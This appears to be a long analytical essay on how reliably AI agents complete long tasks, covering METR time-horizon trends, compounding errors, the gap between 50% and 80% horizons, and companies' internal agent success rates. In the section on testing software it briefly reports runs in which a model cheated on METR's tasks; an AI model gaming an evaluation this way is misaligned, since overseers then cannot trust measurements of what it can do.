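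The reason longer lists hurt performance is less clear. The model may pick the wrong entry more often, or it may lose track of its own reasoning, which was 1.4 times as long. Zhao examined 1,066 first errors afterwards and found that 727 were consistent with reading an entry one or two places away from the right one. But 402 were also consistent with a slip of five or six places, which suggests that many of the matches were coincidences.

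The risk of an error also rose as the runs went on. In the pilot's 48-step problems, 72% of runs got through the first half without an error. If errors had been no more likely in the second half, at least 51% should have completed all 48 steps without one, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value, its error rate fell back to about the level of a 24-step problem. In real work, someone would have to know that the intermediate result was correct before restarting from it.

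The experiments tested two modest models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be for a leading agent working on software. They do show that the prefix assumption can fail, and in the direction that would make the hazard rate in METR's data appear to rise when it does not. Whether the assumption fails for METR's tasks depends partly on whether tasks that take people longer also give an agent more material at the start. That seems likely for work on large programs, but nobody has measured it.

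### Why steps get harder

Claude Opus 5 is the strongest model known to show a similar effect. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several unrelated ones into a single prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower than when it answered such questions one at a time. The researchers measured single-question accuracy in fresh runs, so lucky answers during selection do not explain the drop.

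The open-weight models lost more, and Li and colleagues traced the loss to the models reasoning less about each question. In the median case, reasoning per question was proportional to k^(−0.54), where k is here the number of questions. With ten questions, each received less than 30% of the reasoning it would have received alone. The models still handled questions that needed little reasoning, but they often failed those that needed a lot. They were far from the limit on how much text they could process.

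Models also tended to fail on the same questions across prompt sizes, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for noise. The correlation between different models was only 0.24, so different models often fail on different questions.

Reduced reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because on Zhao's chained problems Qwen3-8B wrote more per step as the problems grew longer. But *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long unrelated input shortened models' reasoning and made them check their work less often. Inserting an instruction to check everything again recovered part of the lost accuracy in both models tested.

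Some steps get harder because they depend on something further back. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3 models process long series of records while keeping a count and noticing repeated items. The models made more mistakes about which items they had already seen as the runs grew longer, because longer runs contained repeats from further back and more new items that a model could mistake for old ones. The models did not get worse at recognising a repeat from a fixed distance back. They made no counting errors until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, after which the count failed in every trial.

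In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the role of input length. Mittal tested nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, on synthetic tasks with a known answer at every step. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Some of that decline may be the same error counted more than once, because a wrong value carries forward to later steps. In a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with four links but only 27% of the time with sixteen.

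Shortening the models' visible history made their performance decline faster, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. But the shortened history also left out some of the models' own earlier work. Zhao's comparison isolates the effect of length better because the added list entries were irrelevant to the steps being scored. The results are compatible if agents perform worse both when they see material they don't need and when they lose material they do need.

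### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own mistakes can also make later steps harder, so its error rate can rise as a task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues assume a constant error rate when they argue, optimistically, that small gains in accuracy per step greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. They point out that METR's exponential trend requires only smaller and smaller gains. Qwen3-8B had an 87% success rate on Zhao's 24-step problems. A constant error rate would give 76% (87% squared) on 48-step problems, but the model achieved at most 22%.

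Sinha and colleagues tested how earlier errors affect Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three models with more than 200 billion: Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. When the history contained only correct answers, the three larger models were almost perfect even at turn 100. Greater size had largely removed the effect of length, but earlier mistakes still made these models less accurate. Asking models to verify their answers did not fully solve this problem, though deleting the earlier turns helped.

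The reasoning versions of Qwen3 may have avoided the effect of earlier errors because their written reasoning never referred back to earlier answers. Ignoring earlier answers works in a test where each turn supplies what the model needs, but an agent repairing a program has to build on what it did an hour ago. Sinha and colleagues also found the effect in three more realistic agent benchmarks, so it is not limited to adding up numbers.

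GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in the single-answer test, which required 80% accuracy, so its result is stronger than a 50% horizon of the same length. By the simple formula, this implies about one error in 10,000 steps. The next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432 steps.

Newer studies confirm that mistakes in the context harm performance, though mostly in smaller or open-weight models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), performance fell by 10 to 42% after a model had seen one earlier mistake and by 24 to 62% after five. Wrong answers were often copies of the earlier ones, and models became more confident after seeing an answer, even a false one. Agents can also repeat failed actions. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and even more likely after two or three failures. Error messages that quoted the failed call, as Python's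 do by default, made a repeat about twice as likely.

Still, a single mistake often does not ruin the result. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without addressing it in another 45%. The error led to a wrong answer in the remaining 28%. These chains of reasoning were short, so an error had few later steps to affect. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the original error and its visible result was two-thirds of the run.

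## How fast reliability has improved on benchmarks

METR's figures on tasks that software can score give little support to the idea that agents' ability is growing fast while their reliability barely improves. If that were happening, agents could complete longer and longer tasks half the time and still make too many errors to do easy ones unsupervised. Anyone who expects unreliability to hold back superhuman agents for long has to assume something like this. The assumption looks stronger for work that requires judgement, and for agents' ability to handle small changes in a task and recognise their own errors.

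### METR's trend at a 50% success rate

In March 2025, METR estimated that the best agents' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster in recent years, but how much faster depends on the starting year and the tasks.

| Models counted | Task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Original, 170 tasks | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
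| From 2023 | Original | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| From 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| From 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Longer tasks added | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first five doubling times come from METR and include confidence intervals where METR gave them. The last comes from Faisal, who cites the news site The Information.

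Changing the task set alone shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. On the new set, the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But growth since 2024 is also faster than the longer trend on the original tasks, so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) reported a milder acceleration, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

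The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it shows neither a slowdown nor a clear further speed-up. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. Newsroom America and Faisal, however, both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is closer to the pace since 2023.

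Forecasters have misjudged this series in both directions. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that month. Cotra (2026) describes the opposite mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours the next month. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a work week, near the top of her range.

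### The gap between 50% and 80%

GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a difference of a factor of 5.5. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, the horizons were about 14.5 hours and 1 hour 3 minutes, a factor of 14. On these numbers, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, while the 80% horizon grew only two and a half times. This comparison is the best candidate in METR's data for evidence that reliability lags behind ability.

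Part of the difference arises because GPT-5's horizons were measured on the original tasks and Opus 4.6's on the enlarged set. On the enlarged set, GPT-5's 50% horizon is 214 minutes. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, and two days later Cotra gave Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, which is about 3.4 times GPT-5's. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still only a little over an hour, so the gap between its two horizons remained unusually wide, at a factor of about ten.

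That gap depends a lot on the easiest tasks. When METR recalculated it, counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the factor fell to about four, which was normal in 2025. If Opus 4.6 really does sometimes fail ten-minute tasks, that matters to anyone who wants to leave it unsupervised. But if some of those tasks are faulty, the wide gap is weak evidence about the agent.

The ratio between the two horizons also depends on how the curves are fitted. METR's usual method estimates a separate slope for each model, which lets the ratio vary. Using one slope for all models forces the ratio to be the same for every model. The shared slope predicts unseen results better on eleven of the twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, so there is little reason to read a trend into the ratios of individual models.

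Even in the unfavourable comparison, the 80% horizon rose from 25 to 63 minutes in six months. That is a doubling every four and a half months, much faster than the seven-month doubling METR originally found for the 50% horizon. Progress was slow only compared with the most aggressive forecasts. β-redex, a commenter in tdo's thread, read a curve from *AI 2027* as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR's figure for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about a quarter of that.

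It is harder to say whether the gap has widened since then. METR's series on these tasks ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. METR warned then that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, but still called the trends at 50% and 80% very similar. Neither Newsroom America nor Faisal gives an 80% horizon from the November update.

The data up to May fit a roughly constant ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons better than a growing one. Even at a constant ratio, the gap in hours grows as the horizons lengthen. At the usual ratio of four to six, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours.

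### Uncertainty at the long end

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the pace of the November update. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the model had nearly saturated the benchmark. When an agent succeeds at most of the available tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the curve's midpoint, and METR had few very long tasks that could have produced more.

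Adding longer tasks helps, but someone then has to determine how long they take people. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR lacked a valid human measurement for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used an expert's figure instead. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are estimates. Timing several professionals on a task that takes each of them a week is slow and expensive, so this problem will probably get worse as agents improve.

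ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take humans widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The estimated doubling time was robust to this uncertainty, but ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias in the estimate because METR has not published the data needed to test for it. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the horizons would be growing faster than measured.

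The testing software also affects the measured horizon somewhat. When METR moved to a new system and reran five models on the original tasks, o3's horizon was 17% lower and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% higher, though both stayed within METR's confidence intervals. METR (2026) also found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated.

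These problems concern the level of the horizon more than its growth. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI affects the growth itself. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes in early 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so the best agents crossed nearly all of that range in two years. Each doubling in those years took less improvement than it does now, and part of the apparent speed-up may only reflect how little difficulty rises with task length in that range. By the same reasoning, keeping up the pace from 30 minutes to a work week was harder than it looks from the straight line on METR's chart.

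In August 2025, the best 80% horizon was 25 minutes, still inside the flat stretch. Its growth until then may therefore overstate how much more reliable agents had become, and it could grow more slowly after that even if agents keep improving at the same rate. But the flat stretch can't explain the wide gap for Opus 4.6, because both of that model's horizons are above 30 minutes.

### Work that software cannot score

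AI companies can use automatic checks like METR's for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when its answer passes. The benchmarks may therefore measure the work that is easiest to improve. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

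In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. The model gets no feedback on its idea while it works, and a researcher might not know whether the idea was good either until someone had built the evaluation and run it on several models. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

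The models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. The results on evaluation design are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, while Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. But both also say METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These statements can all be true if a design can clear the bar and still not be one METR would use, but neither account defines the bar. Most likely, the best model came close to producing a usable evaluation but did not succeed.

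Neither account includes scores for human designs on the same scale. The models fell short of METR's needs, but METR presumably rejects many of its own researchers' ideas, so its standard may be higher than the average researcher meets. Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, but two grades on a rough scale are not enough to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

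METR's tests of individual models show the same unevenness. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

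An agent that picks the wrong measure of success at the start of a project can carry out every later step correctly and still produce something useless. More careful execution would not fix this, nor would rerunning the agent if it tends to make the same choice.

METR (2026) judged that by September, Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest has a clear score, training time, whereas a research project rarely has one. METR (2026) had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 that month, using the same contest and a dataset of conceptual arguments. Its newer evaluations therefore cover work both with and without checkable answers, but only work with checkable answers has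 a long record.

OpenAI has found a similar shortfall on tasks that its own employees assign. Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) make the most direct claim that reliability is improving slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they tested 15 models on two benchmarks and scored them on twelve metrics. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly and lagged noticeably behind accuracy. Models from different companies had similar scores, which the researchers interpret as an industry-wide plateau.

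The metrics fall under four headings, which the group took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency compares repeated runs of the same task. The metrics cover whether the outcomes agree, whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and how much its costs vary.
- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under some disturbance, divided by its normal accuracy. The disturbance might be a tool that times out, data fields in a different order, or a request to "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".
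- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results.
- Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does.

The group left safety out of the overall score because it did not want averaging to hide rare catastrophes. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get an excellent average. For comparison, the group cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

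The group designed these metrics to be independent of accuracy, and that makes the headline finding easy to misread. If p is an agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs, its consistency of outcome on that task is

(2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails, and it is 0 at a success rate of 50%. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% on every task succeeds four times as often, but its score stays at exactly 0.36. On the way, the score drops to zero and comes back. A flat line on this metric is therefore compatible with a large gain in how often an agent succeeds, which is what an employer would usually mean by reliability.

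Consistency of outcome makes up a third of the consistency score, which makes up a third of the total, so it contributes one ninth. Variation in the agent's costs contributes just as much, and so does variation in its choice and order of actions. An auditor may care a great deal about variation in actions, but it hardly matters for a forecast of superhuman agents, since a mathematician who finds a different valid proof on every attempt is still reliable in the sense relevant to timelines. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave this part out for open-ended creative work.

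The robustness and predictability metrics are more directly relevant to unsupervised work. An agent that handles a task in testing but fails when a database returns its columns in another order will keep surprising its users. If an agent can accurately estimate its chance of being wrong, it can ask for help when that chance is high and work alone otherwise, so a firm could use it even with a fairly high failure rate. The group lists predictability and consistency as most in need of research.

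For predictability, the overall score uses 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Unlike the consistency metric, the predictability score tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, and one that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% scores about 0.95, even though neither agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. The group measures this ability separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, but does not include it in the overall score.

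The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the plateau may have ended since. It also covers only two benchmarks, a narrow base for a claim about the whole industry. But METR's horizons do not contradict the finding, because METR tests agents under fixed conditions and does not score their confidence. Agents could get much better at METR's tasks without improving on what Rabanser and colleagues measured.

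### Which kinds of reliability lag

On a fixed task that software can score, failures are becoming rarer fairly quickly. On METR's curve, the odds of failure are (t/h)^β, where t is the task's length, h is the agent's horizon and β is the slope. Each doubling of the horizon therefore multiplies the odds by 2^(−β), which is a cut of 43% with a slope of 0.8. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the odds of failure halve about every four and a half months with that slope, and every six months with a slope of 0.6, which is roughly what the wide gap for Opus 4.6 implies. With a slope of 0.8, GPT-5, whose horizon is 214 minutes, would fail a little over a quarter of one-hour tasks, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail about one in twenty.

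Models' ability to succeed several times in a row is probably improving at a similar rate. Requiring four successes out of four shortens the horizon by a factor of about 2.4. If that factor stays the same across model generations, the stricter horizon doubles as often as the ordinary one.

The curve is least trustworthy for the last few percent of reliability. It implies that failures on a short task keep shrinking towards zero as agents improve, but Opus 4.6 still failed some tasks of under 15 minutes when its 50% horizon was about 12 hours. If some of those failures were real mistakes that persist as models improve, the 99% horizon could stall while the 50% and 80% horizons keep doubling. METR's expectation of a shared trend is a reasonable default, but nobody can check it without measurements at 99%.

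Better evidence shows slow progress in coping with altered conditions and in judging when an answer is wrong, though it comes mainly from one study with a debatable overall score. Models have clearly improved at open-ended judgement within a year but still fall short, and nobody knows how fast they are improving. These weaknesses compound each other, because people most need an agent to notice its own mistakes in work that software cannot score.

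## How often agents succeed at real research work

When OpenAI's researchers give an agent a job that would take a person half a day, the agent usually doesn't finish it without help. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On METR's checkable tasks, the best agents by then had a 50% chance of completing work that would take a person about a work week.

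Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unassisted on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Task length may explain part of that difference. The other 75% of inference and serving tasks can include some that agents finished after a researcher stepped in, so the figure doesn't support the claim by Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that agents failed 75% of such tasks.

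Such help is common. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that share was the same in October, an unassisted success rate of 35% would mean that agents succeeded on more than 70% of tasks in that band, with or without help. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the 70% gives only a rough idea of how much the success rate rises when assisted successes are counted. An intervention also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake, since the researcher may have left something out of the request or changed their mind after seeing the first results.

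OpenAI announced in the same September report that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents could meet that goal and still fail at most tasks that take a single working day when they work without human help.

### How OpenAI judges success and length

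OpenAI's data come only from records of its researchers' sessions with agents. For the September report, it judged whether a task succeeded using what it calls an agentic classifier, in effect an AI agent that examines the session. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed, because OpenAI, unlike METR, did not time people doing the tasks.

OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome. If, for example, a third of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The measured rate could be too high or too low, because researchers may leave no clear record when they give up on a hopeless session or when they take a good result and move on.

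Mistakes in the estimated task lengths have a more predictable effect. They put some one-hour tasks in the two-to-four-hour band and some two-day tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band, so success rates in neighbouring bands look more alike than they are. This flattens the curve of success against length, which shortens the estimated 80% horizon even if the 50% horizon doesn't change.

### Whether the agents or the assignments changed

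The unassisted success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents.

A change in assignments could greatly raise the average success rate even if agents don't improve at any task. If the success rates for the two kinds of work above stay at 79% and 25%, but monitoring rises from a tenth of the tasks to four-tenths, the average goes from 30% to 47%. Something like this may have happened. In September OpenAI reported that monitoring runs was one of the categories of agent use that had grown most notably since January, although it measured use in tokens, not number of tasks.

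After a few months, researchers also learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them, or they write better instructions. Both raise the success rate. But as agents improve, people trust them with harder work, which can lower the rate. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because a four-hour task is harder if it requires a design decision. The net bias could go either way, but changed assignments seem unlikely to explain the whole rise, given how much agents improved on fixed benchmarks in the same months.

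OpenAI's 46% success rate is also hard to interpret because it covers only the work that researchers chose to delegate. If they didn't delegate jobs they expected an agent to fail at, the success rate on all of their work would be lower.

### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google has begun to publish similar data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The figures in Naam's essay imply that agents inside Google have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. The model's safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development but that humans remain involved.

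Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This measure can't be converted into a success rate, since an agent that needs three corrections could presumably still count as leading. A rise shows that agents are taking on more of the work, but it is compatible with almost any failure rate.

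### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

On 21 November 2026, Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with the horizons expected from benchmarks. For matched models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

METR has not published an 80% horizon for every recent model, so the benchmark side of the comparison uses expected horizons for the models that lack one. These are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Models with both an index score and a METR horizon show how the horizon tends to grow with the score, and the same relation is applied to models that have only a score. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score had been rising by about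 14 points a year. If horizons double every 3.6 months, one doubling corresponds to about four points.

Naam also gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the matched comparison uses the same internal figures, its benchmark horizons are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model and 6.2 hours for Google's.

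Twelve minutes is short. According to tdo, o3 and Claude Opus 4 already had 80% horizons of 20 minutes on METR's tasks before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent pace, agents' performance on real work would lag their benchmark performance by a year and a half.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table shows two fits of METR's curve to the two bands, one with a separate slope for each month and one with a slope of 0.8 for both months. The fits treat the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints.

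| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% horizon, shared slope | 34 minutes | 2 hours 27 minutes | 4.3 times |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 4.3 times |

The October figures of 16 and 26 minutes are close enough to Naam's estimate of 12 minutes to suggest that his estimate is of the right order of magnitude. But they are sensitive to small changes in the success rates. If the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 16-minute figure would rise to 24 minutes, and at 37% it would fall to 9 minutes.

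The table matters more for another of Naam's claims, that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the benchmarks or *AI 2027* would predict. With separate slopes, the 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October. With a shared slope, it more than quadrupled, doubling every 3.3 months, slightly faster than METR's trend. A shared slope predicts better on METR's data, but nobody has shown that it does on OpenAI's. Success rates on two-to-eight-hour tasks can't show how fast an 80% horizon of a few minutes is growing. Rates on tasks of ten or twenty minutes would be much better evidence.

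### The index, Anthropic's lead and impossible tasks

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Its scale is arbitrary, like that of IQ, and a model's score depends on which benchmarks the index includes. But the score of OpenAI's model would have to be about 21 points too high to explain a factor of 33.

There is better reason to doubt the 26.7-hour figure. An agent's 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, so an agent with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours should have a 50% horizon of roughly 107 to 160 hours, or about three to four work weeks. METR's November update put the best agents' 50% horizon at about one work week, or 40 hours, so the conversion seems to overstate the leading models' horizon by a factor of around three or four. A 50% horizon of 40 hours would normally go with an 80% horizon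 of seven to ten hours, which is close to the matched figure of 6.6 hours, so the ratio of 33 is believable but the ratio of 133 probably isn't.

If Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals, figures from OpenAI and Google would be poor evidence about the best agents. Such a lead could explain some of the difference between the ratios of 133 and 33, since the larger one compares the best models on the index with the results of two particular companies. It can't explain the matched ratio, which compares each company's results with the expected performance of its own model. Anthropic's agents might still do better on real work than their scores suggest, and the company has published nothing that would rule this out, which Naam complains about. But Epoch AI found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on its index, and no model it tried on real work met its standard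 for employees.

The most serious objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. METR's tasks have solutions, but a researcher at OpenAI may ask an agent to fix a fault that no one can reproduce, or to find a speed-up that the hardware rules out. Failing at such a task doesn't show that the agent is unreliable. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the measured 80% horizon. If 10% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.8, its 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be 2.4 times as long as the measured one. With 15% impossible the factor is 5.7, and with 19% it is 42, which is more than enough to close the whole gap. At 20%, an agent that never failed a possible task would only just reach 80% overall.

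Nobody knows the real share, and it may differ between short and long tasks. For requests that should take a person ten minutes, 19 per cent seems high, but 5 or 10 per cent does not if we include requests too vague for anyone to satisfy.

A human success rate on the same assignments would make these results easier to interpret. METR's human testers, for example, have a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and a slope of 0.56, which implies an 80% horizon of about eight minutes. That is shorter than the 12 minutes Naam finds for OpenAI's agents, yet few employers would conclude that a professional can't be left alone with a 15-minute task. The testers lacked context, so the figure understates what a good employee does in a familiar job. Even so, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes is weaker evidence of unreliability than it seems.

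### What the gap consists of

Much of the factor of 33 could arise because METR and OpenAI define task length differently. METR measures how long tasks take people new to the code, whereas OpenAI presumably estimates how long they take its own researchers. Kwa and colleagues found that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on METR's own code. If the same holds more generally, restating METR's horizons in insiders' time would shrink the ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7.

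The engineers whom an Automated Coder would have to replace are insiders, so the 12-minute horizon, measured in insiders' time, may be more informative for forecasting that milestone than the 6.6-hour horizon measured in outsiders' time.

Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would raise Naam's ratio to between 42 and 49. A systematic error in METR's human times could more than double the ratio or more than halve it.

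Messier tasks probably account for a good part of the remaining gap, but how much is hard to estimate. Naam thinks benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because software has to score them, and he credits METR with recognising the problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's own researchers, in interviews with the company, criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". Messiness also overlaps with the difference between insiders and outsiders, since tasks are messy partly because their instructions leave out what a colleague would already know. Multiplying separate estimates for the two would count some of the gap twice.

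Unreliability in the narrower sense explains less of the gap than Naam's choice of an 80% success rate might suggest. At a 50% success rate, the matched OpenAI model should have a horizon of about 26 to 40 hours on the benchmark, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 hours on the company's own work, a ratio of roughly 11 to 18. Most of the gap is therefore already present at 50%, and raising the standard to 80% adds only a factor of two or three.

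Even that extra factor may come from combining different kinds of work rather than from agents' results varying between attempts. When some work succeeds 79% of the time and other work 25%, the combined curve is flatter than the curve for either kind alone, and a flatter curve shortens the 80% horizon. An agent that always handled monitoring and always failed at serving code would produce the same effect, even though its results were consistent. To distinguish these explanations, a company would have to give its agents the same real assignment several times, as METR does with its tasks.

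## Turning a reliability requirement into a date

When a forecaster requires a higher success rate, the forecast date becomes later by the time agents need to reach that rate. Suppose an agent completes 40-hour tasks half the time and eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. To complete 40-hour tasks 80% of the time, its 80% horizon has to grow fivefold, which takes about 2.3 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the pace in METR's November 2026 update, that takes a little over eight months.

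In general,

delay = D × log₂(h_50 / h_s)

where D is the doubling time, h_50 the 50% horizon and h_s the horizon at the required success rate s. The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons. The length of the task doesn't appear, so going from 50% to 80% costs as many months for a day-long task as for a year-long one. The formula assumes that both horizons double at the same steady pace.

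The table gives the delay in months for the four failure curves, using the same round parameters as before. The 7-month doubling time is the one METR (2026) gives for its original data from 2019 to 2025.

| Curve | 80% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 99% success, 3.6 months | 80% success, 7 months | 99% success, 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 6 | 22 | 11 | 43 |
| Hilton's version, β = 1 | 7 | 24 | 14 | 46 |
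| METR's logistic, β = 0.8 | 9 | 30 | 18 | 58 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 10 | 37 | 19 | 71 |

The 80% delays are fairly well supported, since the measured ratio of four to six between the two horizons corresponds to a delay of seven to nine months at the recent pace. The 99% delays come from extrapolation alone. Beyond 99%, each further tenfold cut in failures adds 12 to 20 months at that pace.

METR notes that tasks where failures are costly and results are hard to check are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On these curves, a 98% requirement adds 18 to 31 months at the recent pace.

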